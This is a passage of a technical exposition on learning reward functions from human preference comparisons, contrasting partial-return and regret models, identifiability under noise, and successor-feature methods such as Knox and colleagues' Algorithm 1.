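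Longer segments don't remove the problem, because the route can also be longer. Let the exit cost $F$, and let the other route take $n+1$ steps at a cost of $x$ each. A segment of $n$ steps can't show the whole route. As long as $nx$ is less than $F$, the ranking of $n$-step segments stays the same, but the best choice changes when $x$ passes $F/(n+1)$. With $n = 2$ and an exit cost of 12, for instance, costs of 3 and 5 per step give the same ranking and opposite best routes. (The condition in Knox and colleagues' general recipe appears to contain a misprint. In the one-step example it would require a cost above 15 per step, which would make the exit the best segment instead of the worst.)

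### Adding a constant to every reward

Partial return has another problem in the grid, which random mistakes don't fix. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the partial return of every $n$-step segment by $nc$, so the difference in partial return between any two segments of equal length stays the same, and so does the probability of preferring either one. With discounting, each partial return rises by $c(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1})$, which also cancels.

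Adding a constant to every reward can completely change the optimal behavior. In the grid, adding 2 turns the reward for each move from −1 into +1, so the agent should now avoid the goal for as long as it can instead of trying to reach it. The comparisons fit both reward functions equally well.

Adding a constant to the reward at each step can change the optimal policy whenever the agent's choices affect how long the task lasts, as they do in most tasks that end in success or failure. If every attempt lasts equally long, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the optimal policy stays the same. This is also true when a language model chooses among complete answers to one prompt and the task then ends. Papers on reward learning often state the ambiguity as a routine fact. For example, *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*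 (2026) notes that pairwise preferences identify a reward only up to an additive constant.

Unlike partial return, regret changes with the constant. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, so that returns stay finite, and the agent starts next to the goal. In one clip it steps into the goal, and in the other it steps away. Each clip contains one move, so the partial return model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, whether moves are worth −1 or +1. With −1 per move, the regrets are 0 for finishing and 1.71 for stepping away, so the regret model gives finishing an 85% chance of being preferred. With +1 per move, never finishing has a return of 10, while finishing now has a return of 1. The regrets are then 9 for finishing and 0 for stepping away, and the chance that finishing is preferred falls to about 0.01%.

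### Fixing the reward after the end

Knox and colleagues propose a fix for partial return. They treat the end of the task as a state the agent can never leave, set the reward there to zero, and include clips in which the task ends before the clip does. The learner can then no longer add a constant to every reward, because the end state's reward must stay at zero.

In the earlier pair of three-step clips, the partial returns are −2 and −3, and only the first agent reaches the goal, one step before its clip ends. People choose the first clip 73% of the time. If the learner adds 2 to the reward of each move but keeps the reward for the step after the goal fixed at zero, the partial returns become 2 and 3, and the prediction falls to 27%. The comparison can therefore show whether moves are good or bad. If that step's reward were not fixed at zero, the learner could add 2 to it as well. The partial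 returns would then be 4 and 3, and the prediction would stay at 73%.

This assumes that people also treat the time after the end as worth nothing, which Knox and colleagues doubt is always true. If finishing early frees a robot for other useful work, a person might count that as a benefit, and the learner would misjudge the penalty for each move. The zero also comes from the designer rather than from the comparisons. Still, it makes a large practical difference. Without clips that end early, Knox and colleagues' partial return learner did worse than random behavior on their human data.

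According to Knox and colleagues, other researchers have set the constant by normalizing the learned rewards, passing them through a function that limits their range, or penalizing large parameters in the reward function. These methods select a constant, but nothing in the comparisons shows that it is the right one. For example, if normalizing means shifting the average reward to zero, every move in the grid would have a reward of 0, and the agent would have no reason to reach the goal. Many researchers also make every attempt the same length, and Knox and colleagues ask them to explain how this affects which policies are optimal.

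*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) takes a related approach to models that assign each response an average reward and a noise level. In these models, comparisons alone don't determine a constant shift in the rewards or a common scale for the rewards and the noise. Two anchors, based on whether a response's score exceeds fixed thresholds, are enough to determine both. Like the zero after termination, the anchors come from outside the comparisons.

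### One-step segments and the discount factor

The discount factor can be just as hard to recover. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 3 and finish, or wait one step and receive 5. Waiting is better with $\gamma = 0.9$, when it is worth 4.5, but taking the 3 is better with $\gamma = 0.5$, when waiting is worth 2.5.

A one-step clip of taking the reward has a partial return of 3, and a one-step clip of waiting has a partial return of 0. Under the partial return model, people choose the clip of taking the reward 95% of the time whether $\gamma$ is 0.9 or 0.5, because discounting only affects rewards after the first step. Even unlimited comparisons would then give no information about $\gamma$. Under the regret model, people choose the waiting clip 82% of the time when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 38% of the time when $\gamma = 0.5$, because the optimal advantage includes the discounted value of the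 later reward.

Knox and colleagues consider this case important because the best-known uses of human comparisons to train language models have one-step segments. If one response ends the task, there are no later rewards to discount, so the problem doesn't arise. The problem matters when the conversation continues and earlier responses affect later ones. A designer can also choose a discount factor, as Skalse and colleagues do when they treat it as known, but then the choice doesn't come from the comparisons.

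### Does noise rescue partial return?

The lottery and exit examples both assume that people never make mistakes. Real people do, and under the logistic rule, how often they do reveals how large the difference between two options is. In the exit task, people would choose a step with a penalty of 4 over the exit 99.8% of the time, and a step with a penalty of 6 98.2% of the time. With enough answers, a learner could tell the two steps apart and find the best route.

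Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare segments of any length by partial return, with logistic noise of a known strength, their answers determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. The proof allows comparisons between a single transition and an empty segment, whose partial return is zero. People would choose a transition with reward $r$ over the empty segment with probability logistic($r$), so the learner could calculate $r$ from how often they choose it. Adding a constant to every reward would also be detectable, because it changes the partial return of a one-step segment but not of an empty one.

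This result is stronger than the regret theorem, which guarantees only the optimal policies. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) contains a similar result for the case where people compare complete trajectories and can see everything relevant. How often people choose one trajectory over another reveals the difference in return between them, and these differences determine the optimal policy.

Knox and colleagues reply that noiseless answers may be rare but are possible, and that when people base them on partial return, no learning method can recover the missing information. They also point to earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning that assumes perfect demonstrations. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also assumes noiseless regret comparisons in its proof that a repaired reward function leads to a policy at least as good as a reference policy.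 It justifies the assumption on the grounds that the trajectories being compared are clearly different.

Their most convincing reply is that researchers usually add noise to a model to represent human error, and an algorithm shouldn't need people to make errors in one exact pattern. They call relying on such a pattern "an undesirable crutch". Skalse and colleagues themselves caution that their results depend heavily on the precise form of the noise and on unlimited data.

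The lottery shows why both conditions matter. With rewards on their original scale, people would mistakenly choose the safe clip over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11, and about once in 8,000 if it were 9. These mistakes are too rare for any experiment to measure the difference by asking people. The regret model predicts that people choose the risky clip over the safe one 62% of the time with the larger prize and 38% with the smaller, a difference that a few dozen answers could detect.

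That advantage depends on how noisy people's choices are. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, people would choose a win over the safe clip 75% of the time with the larger prize and 71% with the smaller. Under the regret model, the percentages would be about 51% and 49%. Learning from either model would then take thousands of answers, so regret wouldn't necessarily be easier to learn from.

The form of the noise is a more lasting problem. On this smaller scale, people choose the safe clip over a loss 73% of the time. The partial return learner recommends gambling if people choose a win over the safe clip more often than they choose the safe clip over a loss. But suppose people pay closer attention whenever a clip shows a loss, and therefore choose the safe clip over the loss 79% of the time. With a prize of 11, the learner would estimate that the loss outweighs the prize and recommend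 the safe action, although gambling is optimal.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a general version of this argument. It writes the log-odds of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ as

$$\ln \frac{q_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}} = \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij},$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the probability of choosing $i$, $v$ is the reward, $\beta_{ij}$ is the attention that the person pays to this pair, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default tendency toward one of the options. If attention and defaults can differ from pair to pair, any set of rewards can fit any set of percentages. More comparisons don't help, and neither does a larger reward model.

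The same objection applies to regret, but it is weaker. With each segment's negated regret in place of $v$, people still choose the segment with less regret more than half of the time if attention varies but never falls to zero and there are no defaults. This preserves the order of the segments, and the optimal policies depend only on that order. Defaults can be more harmful, because a strong enough tendency toward the worse segment makes people choose it more than half of the time.

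The regret model requires weaker assumptions about noise than the partial return model does, but the theorem still assumes that the learner uses the same rule as the people who answer. If their attention varies and the learner fits an ordinary logistic model, the answers still contain the right order, but minimizing the loss isn't guaranteed to recover it.

### What logistic noise adds to regret

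When the noise really is logistic, regret comparisons reveal much more than the optimal policies. Take a segment that begins with action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues optimally. Its regret is $-A^*(s,a)$. Compare it with an optimal segment, whose regret is zero, and let $p$ be the fraction of people who choose the first. The regret model gives

$$p = \text{logistic}\big(A^*(s,a)\big), \qquad \text{so} \qquad A^*(s,a) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

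The learner can do this for every state and action. For example, if people choose a step left in the grid over an optimal step 12% of the time, the optimal advantage of the step left is −2. If the noise level were unknown, the inferred advantages would all be off by the same positive factor.

The reward function still isn't unique. By definition,

$$A^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big] - V^*(s),$$

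and the learner knows the left side but not $V^*$. It can pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state and is zero once the task has ended, and then set

$$r_\Phi(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')].$$

With $\gamma$ below 1, the optimal value function for this reward is $\Phi$. Adding the discounted value of the next state to the reward gives $A^*(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. This sum is largest when $a$ is optimal, because then $A^*(s,a) = 0$ and the sum equals $\Phi(s)$. The optimal advantages are the same for every choice of $\Phi$, so no regret comparison can distinguish these reward functions.

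Choosing the true $V^*$ for $\Phi$ recovers the expected rewards of the original task. For the agent three cells from the goal, a step left has a reward of −2 − 3 + 4 = −1. Setting $\Phi$ to zero everywhere makes the reward equal to $A^*$, so a step right has a reward of 0 and a step left has a reward of −2. Knox and colleagues later studied what happens when a learner mistakes $A^*$ for the reward.

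This freedom is called potential-based shaping, and Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal. It can't produce the harmful constant in the grid, because no choice of $\Phi$ adds the same amount to every reward. When an action's outcome is random, the learner also can't recover how the reward varies across the possible next states, because regret depends only on the action's average reward.

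Skalse and colleagues find exactly these two ambiguities when a learner observes a demonstrator who chooses actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with $A^*$, which makes sense because such a demonstrator also reveals nothing about the reward beyond $A^*$. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the shaping result to larger state and action spaces for a related kind of noisy demonstrator. For language models, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty for departing from a reference model, and an optimal policy again determines the $Q$-function only up to a term that depends solely on the state.

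All of this extra information about $A^*$ comes from the exact percentages. A regret learner that uses it depends on the form of the noise just as a partial return learner does.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees only that regret identifies the set of optimal policies, and many reward functions share the same set. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward function partially identifiable when the data leave it ambiguous in this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarizes the theorem more broadly, as showing that regret "provably leads to identifiable rewards."

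The ambiguity matters when an agent falls short of optimal behavior. In the grid, every optimal advantage is 0, −1 or −2. With one-step segments and no noise, the answers would be the same if every −2 were −100. Suppose one agent bumps into the wall three times and another steps away from the goal once, but both otherwise act optimally. The second agent does better in the real task, where their total regrets are 3 and 2, but worse with −100, where the totals are 3 and 100. Skalse and colleagues similarly note that practical algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so a learned reward function should perhaps preserve the order of all policies.

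The guarantee also applies only to the task in which people made their comparisons, with the same transition probabilities. In the lottery, full regret is the same for a win and a loss, so regret comparisons can't be used to tell which of the two is better. A reward function that gives 11 for losing and −10 for winning has the same average at even odds as the true one and fits every answer. If the odds of winning later rise to 90%, the gamble's true value is 8.9, but its value under the learned reward function is −7.9.

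Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen with any data that depend on the reward only through $Q^*$. Wherever the transition probabilities change, a function that fits the old data could give any expected reward. Their result relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the learner cannot swap the rewards for winning and losing. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives a related condition: a learner can use advantages in place of rewards to compare policies if it has the correct transition probabilities.

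Real datasets are far smaller than the one in the theorem. The ten-by-ten grid that Knox and colleagues used with human participants has nearly 30 million pairs of three-step segments, and the final dataset had 1,812 answers. A learner has to fill the gaps by assuming that similar situations have similar rewards, and the theorem doesn't address this assumption.

The learner must also calculate regret exactly for every reward function it considers. Regret depends on the optimal value functions, which change with the reward function, so in principle the learner has to solve the whole task again each time it adjusts its reward estimate.

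## Learning a reward function, and the successor features this requires

On a small task, a regret learner could compute $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for each candidate reward function by value iteration, which starts with a guess for the value of each state and repeatedly updates every value from the rewards and the values of the states that can follow, until the values settle. Knox and colleagues trained their regret model for 5,000 passes through the data, so computing the values exactly would have required running value iteration at least 5,000 times. That is feasible on a grid with 100 cells, but many tasks are hard to solve even once.

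Inverse reinforcement learning began with the same problem. In its basic form, the learner guesses a reward function, solves the task for it, compares the resulting behavior with the demonstrations, adjusts the guess and repeats. Knox and colleagues point out that the field became influential anyway, and that much of its research has gone into reducing the computation this inner loop needs. They don't think the amount of computation justifies staying with partial return.

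The regret model also lets us treat a perfect demonstration as a large set of comparisons in which the demonstrated segment wins or ties. Such a demonstration has zero regret, so no other segment can beat it. This does not work under partial return, because the first steps of the best route may collect less reward than some poor alternative.

### Evaluating a policy with one dot product

To avoid the inner loop, Knox and colleagues borrow a method that Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed for agents whose goals change while their environment stays the same. It starts from a *linear reward*:

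$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot w.$$

The vector $\phi$ lists *features* of the transition, which are facts the learner can observe. The learner has to find the vector $w$, which gives each feature a weight.

In the delivery task that Knox and colleagues gave people, a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. The reward is 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. Any other move earns −1 on white road or −2 on brick, and a coin adds 1 while a roadblock subtracts 1. What each move lands on is visible, so the learner only has to find these six numbers.

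The *successor features* of a policy $\pi$ are the totals of each feature that the agent can expect from now on if it follows that policy:

$$\psi_Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s, a_0 = a\right].$$

Every reward in the future is a dot product with the same $w$, so $w$ can come out of the sum:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi_Q^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w.$$

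The successor features of a state are the average of $\psi_Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ over actions, weighted by the policy's probability of taking each one: $\psi_V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\psi_Q^{\pi}(s,a)$. The value of the state is then $V^{\pi}(s) = \psi_V^{\pi}(s) \cdot w$.

Suppose three one-way roads lead from a junction to a finish. Each move gives a reward of −1, and each muddy cell lowers the reward by a further amount that the learner doesn't know. The two features are the number of moves and the number of muddy cells.

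| Road | Moves | Muddy cells | Return if mud costs 0.5 | Return if mud costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 3 | −4.5 | −9 |
| Middle | 5 | 1 | −5.5 | −7 |
| Long | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

A policy that takes the short road has successor features (3, 3) at the junction. If the penalty for mud is 0.5, the weights are (−1, −0.5) and the policy's value is −3 − 1.5 = −4.5. If the penalty is 2, the value is −3 − 6 = −9, which we can compute without running the policy again.

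The learner still has to estimate the successor features once for each policy. They obey the same recursion as ordinary values, with each feature in the role of a reward:

$$\psi_Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \psi_Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right].$$

Any method that can estimate a policy's value can therefore estimate its successor features. Successor features generalize Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts how often each state will occur under a fixed policy.

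In preference learning, a designer has to choose the features without knowing the reward, and a feature the designer leaves out can't influence the learned reward. If the features in the road example counted only moves, no choice of weights could explain why people avoid the short road. Barreto and colleagues say that the linear form isn't restrictive, because one of the features could be the reward itself. That is true for an agent that observes its rewards, but it doesn't help here, where the reward is unknown.

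### The best of a stored set

One dot product gives the value of a policy, but regret requires the value of the best policy, and which policy is best depends on the weights. Knox and colleagues store the successor features of many policies and use whichever policy does best under the current weights:

$$V^*(s) \ge \max_i V^{\pi_i}(s), \qquad Q^*(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

These inequalities hold because no policy can do better than an optimal one. The right-hand sides are lower bounds on the optimal values, and the algorithm uses them as estimates.

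Suppose the learner has stored two policies for the road example. Policy A is optimal when mud has no penalty, so it takes the short road. Policy B is optimal when the penalty is 10 per muddy cell, so it takes the long road. If the true penalty is 2, A's value at the junction is −9 and B's is −8. The estimate of $V^*$ is the higher of these, −8, but the true value is −7, which is achieved by taking the middle road, and neither policy does that.

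Barreto and colleagues' agent uses the same maximum to choose actions, taking the one with the highest $\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$ in each state. By their *generalized policy improvement* theorem, if the stored values are exact, this combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state. It can also do better than all of them. Any policy that starts down the middle road must follow it to the end, so that first step has a $Q$ of −7 under both stored policies. This is higher than −8 and −9, so the combined policy takes a road that neither stored policy uses.

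The reward-learning algorithm uses only the lower bounds. It doesn't compute the value of the combined policy, because that policy changes with the weights and would need new successor features each time.

A second theorem limits how much an agent can lose when no stored policy fits the current weights exactly. With exact successor features, the loss from following the combined policy instead of an optimal one is at most

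$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\; \phi_{\max}\, \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert,$$

where $w_j$ are the weights for which stored policy $j$ is optimal and $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector. The same limit applies to the best single stored policy. Moving from $w_j$ to $w$ changes the reward of any transition by at most $\phi_{\max}\lVert w - w_j\rVert$, and so changes any policy's value by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that amount. In the worst case, the stored policy loses that much and the optimal policy gains it, which is where the 2 comes from.

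The theorem shows that storing policies for similar reward functions helps, but its limit on the loss can be far too loose to be useful. Knox and colleagues computed their successor features with $\gamma = 0.999$, which makes the first factor 2,000. If the current weights were a distance of 1 from the nearest stored ones, the limit would be at least 2,000 in a task where no return is above 50. Distance is also a crude measure of similarity, since doubling every weight moves $w$ a long way without changing which policies are optimal.

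In practice, the combined policy can do much better than the guarantee. Barreto and colleagues tested it in a set of four rooms, where an agent collected objects from three classes on its way to a goal. The rewards for the classes changed every 20,000 transitions, giving 250 tasks. The agent's average return was more than twice that of another method for reusing old policies, whose return was about twice that of ordinary Q-learning. In another test, an agent using neural networks to control a simulated two-joint arm trained on four target positions and also improved at reaching eight others.

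Those experiments measure how well an agent acts, but regret learning needs more precise value estimates. An agent acts well if it picks the best action in each state, even if its value estimates are all too low. Regret learning requires accurate estimates of how much better one action is than another, and it compares these gaps across states.

### Algorithm 1

Knox and colleagues' procedure, Algorithm 1, has two stages, and the first uses no comparisons.

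1. Line 1 takes in a set of policies.
2. Line 2 creates an empty store for successor features.
3. Lines 3 to 7 go through the policies one at a time. For each, the learner estimates $\psi_Q^{\pi}$ and $\psi_V^{\pi}$ and adds them to the store.
4. Lines 8 to 10 adjust the reward weights $\hat w$ repeatedly to reduce the cross-entropy loss on people's answers, using estimates of $V^*$ and $Q^*$ from the store. They stop when some criterion is met, such as a fixed number of passes.
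5. Line 11 returns $\hat w$.

Gradient-based training works best with smooth functions, and a maximum has a kink wherever one policy overtakes another. Knox and colleagues therefore replace it with a weighted average that gives most of the weight to the highest value. In standard softmax form, with $v_i = \psi_V^{\pi_i}(s) \cdot \hat w$, the average is

$$\tilde V(s) = \sum_i \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}\; v_i,$$

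and the same rule turns the stored $Q$ values into $\tilde Q(s,a)$. The temperature $T$ controls how closely the average follows the maximum. For the stored values −9 and −8, $T = 1$ gives weights of 0.27 and 0.73 and an average of −8.27. Knox and colleagues used $T = 0.001$, which gives −8 to hundreds of decimal places. The average never exceeds the maximum, so it is still a lower bound.

The formula printed in the paper raises each value to the power $1/T$, with no exponential, and divides by the sum of the values after raising that sum to the same power. This would give both −9 and −8 a weight of practically zero. Raising each value to the power before summing wouldn't fix the problem, because $(-9)^{1000}$ is far larger than $(-8)^{1000}$, so the worse policy would get nearly all the weight. The exponential form is presumably the intended one.

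The estimates replace the true values in the regret model, so the estimated regret of a step is $\tilde V(s_t) - \tilde Q(s_t,a_t)$.

Suppose a person sees the agent start down the middle road in one clip and the long road in another, and chooses the middle road. If the current weights set the penalty for mud at 4, the first steps down the middle and long roads have $\tilde Q$ values of −9 and −8. The person's choice then has a probability of 0.27 under the model, which adds 1.31 to the loss. With a mud penalty of 2, the values are −7 and −8, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Training therefore lowers the estimated penalty for mud, and each update takes only a few dot products.

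The stored policies serve only to estimate regret, and the learned reward function doesn't have to be one of those that produced them. After training, Knox and colleagues run value iteration on the learned reward function to get the agent's policy, so the regret approximation can affect the agent only through the learned reward weights.

### Errors in the estimated regret

Both $\tilde V$ and $\tilde Q$ are too low whenever the store lacks a good enough policy. Regret is the difference between them, so the estimate can be wrong in either direction. Let $e(s) = V^*(s) - \tilde V(s)$ be the shortfall in state $s$. Without chance or discounting, and with the true maximum in place of the softmax, the intermediate values cancel just as they do in deterministic regret:

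$$\text{estimated regret} = \text{true regret} + e(\text{end state}) - e(\text{start state}).$$

Underestimating the optimal value of a clip's first state makes the clip's decisions look better than they were, while underestimating the optimal value of its last state makes them look worse.

At the junction the shortfall is 1, because the store has no policy that takes the middle road. After the first step there are no more choices, so the shortfall is 0. With mud at 2, the estimates for the three first steps are as follows.

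| First step | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|
| Short road | 2 | 1 |
| Middle road | 0 | −1 |
| Long road | 1 | 0 |

True regret is never negative, but the estimated regret of the middle road is −1. The estimate is negative whenever an action is better than anything the stored policies would do in that state.

If two clips both begin at the junction, the error cancels out, but it matters when they begin in different places. Suppose one clip shows the middle road and the other shows an optimal step from a place where the store is accurate. Both clips have zero regret, so a person who follows the regret model would choose each half the time, but the algorithm would predict that people choose the middle road 73% of the time.

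Errors at the end of a clip can reverse the prediction. Suppose the middle road has a fork after the first move. One branch reaches the finish in four more moves with one muddy cell, as before. A shortcut takes three more moves, all through mud, and a dry detour takes eight more. Policy A ignores mud, so it would take the shortcut for a total of −10 from the junction. Policy B always avoids mud, so it would take the detour for a total of −9. The estimated $Q$ for starting down the middle road is then −9 instead of −7, which makes its estimated regret 1, while the long road's is 0. A person would choose the middle road over the long one 73% of the time, but the algorithm would predict 27%.

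Training can then favor the wrong weights. If this were the only comparison and the reward for each move were fixed at −1, the learner could match the 73% by setting the reward for mud to −1, which makes policy A's muddy shortcut worth −7. The true mud reward of −2 would give a higher loss. Other comparisons might correct the mistake, but the identifiability theorem doesn't guarantee this because it assumes exact regret.

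Replacing $\tilde V(s)$ with the largest $\tilde Q(s,a)$ over all actions would rule out negative estimates. This value is never further from $V^*$ than the maximum over stored policies, and with one-way roads it gives the junction its true value of −7. With the fork, the replacement would change nothing, because the long road still has the largest $\tilde Q$, at −8. Only a policy that takes the right branch at the fork would correct that error.

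### What the designer has to supply

Algorithm 1 needs reward features, a set of policies, and a way to evaluate those policies. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, the evaluations can be calculated directly. Otherwise the agent has to gather experience in the environment. A partial return learner can fit its reward function to the clips alone and needs the environment only later, when the agent learns to act.

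Gathering this experience could be costly, or dangerous on a real robot, since many of the policies would be bad at the task people care about. But the agent may not have to follow every policy. Barreto and colleagues used each transition from the simulated arm to update the successor features of all four policies.

Knox and colleagues built their set of policies from random reward functions. They drew each reward weight from the values −50, −10, −2, −1, 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50, ran value iteration, and took the optimal policy that chooses with equal probability among the optimal actions. They kept the policy if its successor features differed from those of every policy already kept, and stopped after 300 draws in a row produced nothing new. New policies were probably rare by then, because if one draw in 100 still produced one, 300 failures in a row would have only about a 5% chance of occurring.

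For the delivery task, this process produced 70 reward functions. Six weights with nine possible values each allow 531,441 combinations, so many of them must lead to the same behavior, or to behavior that the draws almost never produced. The search had to solve the task at least 370 times, including the final 300 failures. That is still far fewer than 5,000, and the store doesn't depend on anyone's answers, so a designer can reuse it for new comparisons in the same environment.

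They then removed any policy that was optimal under the true reward function. A designer who already had such a policy would have little reason to learn a reward function, so keeping it would have made their test of the algorithm on this task unrealistically easy. The test was still favorable because every true weight in the delivery task (50, −50, −1, −2, 1 and −1) is among the nine values, which gave the random reward functions the right scale and let them come close to the true one. A designer who knew less about the task might draw from a much less useful range.

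The delivery task has no discount, but a bad policy might never end it, and some of its successor features would then be infinite. A discount factor of $\gamma = 0.999$ keeps them finite, so a policy that wanders on white road forever has a value of −1,000. The discount has little effect on good policies, since a reward of 50 that arrives after 20 moves is still worth about 49.

### An unstable loss

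During training, the loss under the regret model repeatedly fell to a low level, spiked and fell again. Knox and colleagues therefore kept the reward function with the lowest loss at any point in the run instead of the last one. They write that a better understanding of these cycles could improve learning, but they don't explain what causes them.

A possible explanation is that the function being fitted changes during training. As long as the same stored policies have the highest values, estimated regret is a linear function of the weights, and fitting it is ordinary logistic regression. When a different policy becomes the highest-valued, the learner starts fitting a different linear function. At a temperature of 0.001 this switch is almost instantaneous, so a small step in the weights can sharply change the direction of the next step. The learning rate of 0.5 also made the steps large, letting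 each weight move by roughly half a point at a time, when most of the true weights are 1 or 2 in size.

Partial return with a linear reward has none of these switches. It is logistic regression throughout, so its loss has no local minima in which training could get stuck. The loss for estimated regret may have them, because estimated regret subtracts one maximum from another.

Choosing the reward function with the lowest training loss risks overfitting, since its low loss may come from chance patterns in the data. Knox and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting with six weights. For richer features, they recommend holding out some comparisons and choosing the reward function that predicts those best.

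Knox and colleagues tuned the learning rate, temperature and length of training for both the regret and partial return models on simulated answers from the delivery task itself. Someone with a new task wouldn't know its true reward function, so they would have to tune on invented reward functions. The regret model was also slower to train than the partial return model, because of the successor features and the softmax. Knox and colleagues consider the extra computation justified if it reduces the number of answers people have to give.

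### Reward features for harder tasks

A reward function may not be linear in any features the designer can name. If the number of states and actions is limited, the designer can give every possible transition its own feature, which is 1 for that transition and 0 for all others. Any reward function is linear in these features. In the delivery task, however, this would mean up to 400 weights instead of six. Knowing that one coin is worth 1 wouldn't help the learner value the next coin, so it would need many more answers, and it couldn't carry the learned rewards over to a new map.

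For larger tasks, Knox and colleagues suggest learning the features with a neural network. They describe a method by Daniel Brown and colleagues (2020), who trained a single network on several prediction problems, most of which need no human labels. The network learns to reconstruct a state from a compressed version, to predict the next state after a given action, and to predict the action or the time elapsed between two states. It also trains on rankings of segments. The activations of its last hidden layer serve as the feature vector $\phi$.

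Features that help predict what happens next don't necessarily include what people care about. A thin patch of mud may barely affect the next state but still matter a lot to the person watching. Training on the ranking problem should help, because it trains the network to detect differences that people respond to.

Another proposal is to train a neural network reward function on the comparisons under partial return and use its last hidden layer as the features for Algorithm 1. This is easy to do with existing tools. But if people judge regret, the network would learn its features while fitting the wrong preference model. It might represent progress toward a goal as though it were reward, and new weights on those features may not separate the two.

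### Choosing and adding policies

How to choose the stored policies is an open question for successor feature methods in general. Knox and colleagues suspect that the set should be diverse, and that some of its policies should do reasonably well under the reward functions encountered during training. Besides drawing reward functions at random, a designer could space them evenly over the range of possible weights, but this quickly becomes impractical because ten values for each of six weights make a million combinations. An imitation learning algorithm could also produce policies from demonstrations.

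Their most promising idea is to add policies during training. At intervals, the learner would solve the task for its current reward function and add the resulting policy to the store. In the fork example, suppose the learner does this when its estimate for mud is 2. The new policy takes the middle road and the right branch, so every estimate becomes exact at those weights. Errors can return as the weights move away, but they are small at first because the store still contains a policy that is optimal for similar weights.

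This brings back the inner loop but runs it less often, say once every few hundred steps instead of at every step. It also uses the computation on reward functions that arise during training, whereas random draws may cover regions that training never reaches. Knox and colleagues suggest this approach but didn't use it in their experiments.

### Scaling to deep networks

Knox and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 only on grids with linear rewards, and suggest deep learning for future work. They are optimistic because researchers have made progress with the inner loop of inverse reinforcement learning, and because Brown and colleagues scaled up an algorithm with similar requirements. Barreto and colleagues showed with a simulated arm that neural networks can learn successor features, but they supplied the features (the distances to the 12 targets) and told the agent which target counted. A preference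 learner would have to learn the weights from people's answers, and in many tasks the features as well.

The discount factor is another obstacle. Deep reinforcement learning often works only with a lower discount factor than the task's true one. If people consider the distant future when they judge clips but the stored values mostly omit it, the learner will interpret their answers incorrectly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a reward 50 steps away keeps only 0.5% of its value, so a decision that loses only that reward appears to have almost no regret. Knox and colleagues expect this weakness of deep reinforcement learning to be temporary, but say that applying the regret model sooner would require more research on how it interacts with discounting.

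Hatgis-Kessell's honors thesis, *A New Model of Human Preferences for Learning Reward Functions*, is based largely on the same work. It proposes designing interfaces that bring people's answers closer to the regret model, rather than making scaling the next priority. It also argues that earlier methods that assume partial return may actually learn an approximation of the optimal advantage function, $A^*$. A learner that estimates $A^*$ directly doesn't need stored policies or successor features, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest advantage.

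## Learning the policy directly from regret-based comparisons

Algorithm 1 searches for a reward function, so it must estimate the optimal advantages each candidate implies. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox and colleagues propose a simpler method that fits the optimal advantages directly, without learning a reward function.

### Fitting the advantages

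The learner starts with a function $\hat A(s,a)$, which can be a table or a neural network, and scores a segment by adding up its values:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{|\sigma|-1} \hat A(s_t,a_t).$$

Training adjusts $\hat A$ to minimize the usual cross-entropy loss on people's answers. The agent then takes the action with the highest $\hat A$ value in each state, $\arg\max_a \hat A(s,a)$, which Knox and colleagues call acting greedily on $\hat A$.

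This method doesn't use $V^*$ or $Q^*$, so it needs no inner loop or successor features. The learner fits $\hat A$ directly, so a clip's score is a plain sum and an update takes no more computation than it does under partial return. The designer doesn't need to supply reward features or a set of policies. The discount factor only affects how much the later steps of a clip count, so it has no effect with one-step clips.

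Training is the same as reward learning under partial return, and can use the same code, provided that the learned reward depends only on the state and action. Afterward, a partial return learner treats the fitted function as a reward and runs reinforcement learning to find the behavior with the highest total reward, whereas the greedy agent picks the action to which the function gives the highest value in the current state.

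Adding a constant to every advantage is harmless here. In the grid example, adding 5 changes the advantages of moving right, down, left and up from 0, −1, −2 and −2 to 5, 4, 3 and 3. The shifted advantages fit comparisons of equally long clips just as well, and the greedy agent still moves right. The shift can even differ between states without changing the agent's behavior, as long as it is the same for every action within a state.

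### Using advantages as rewards

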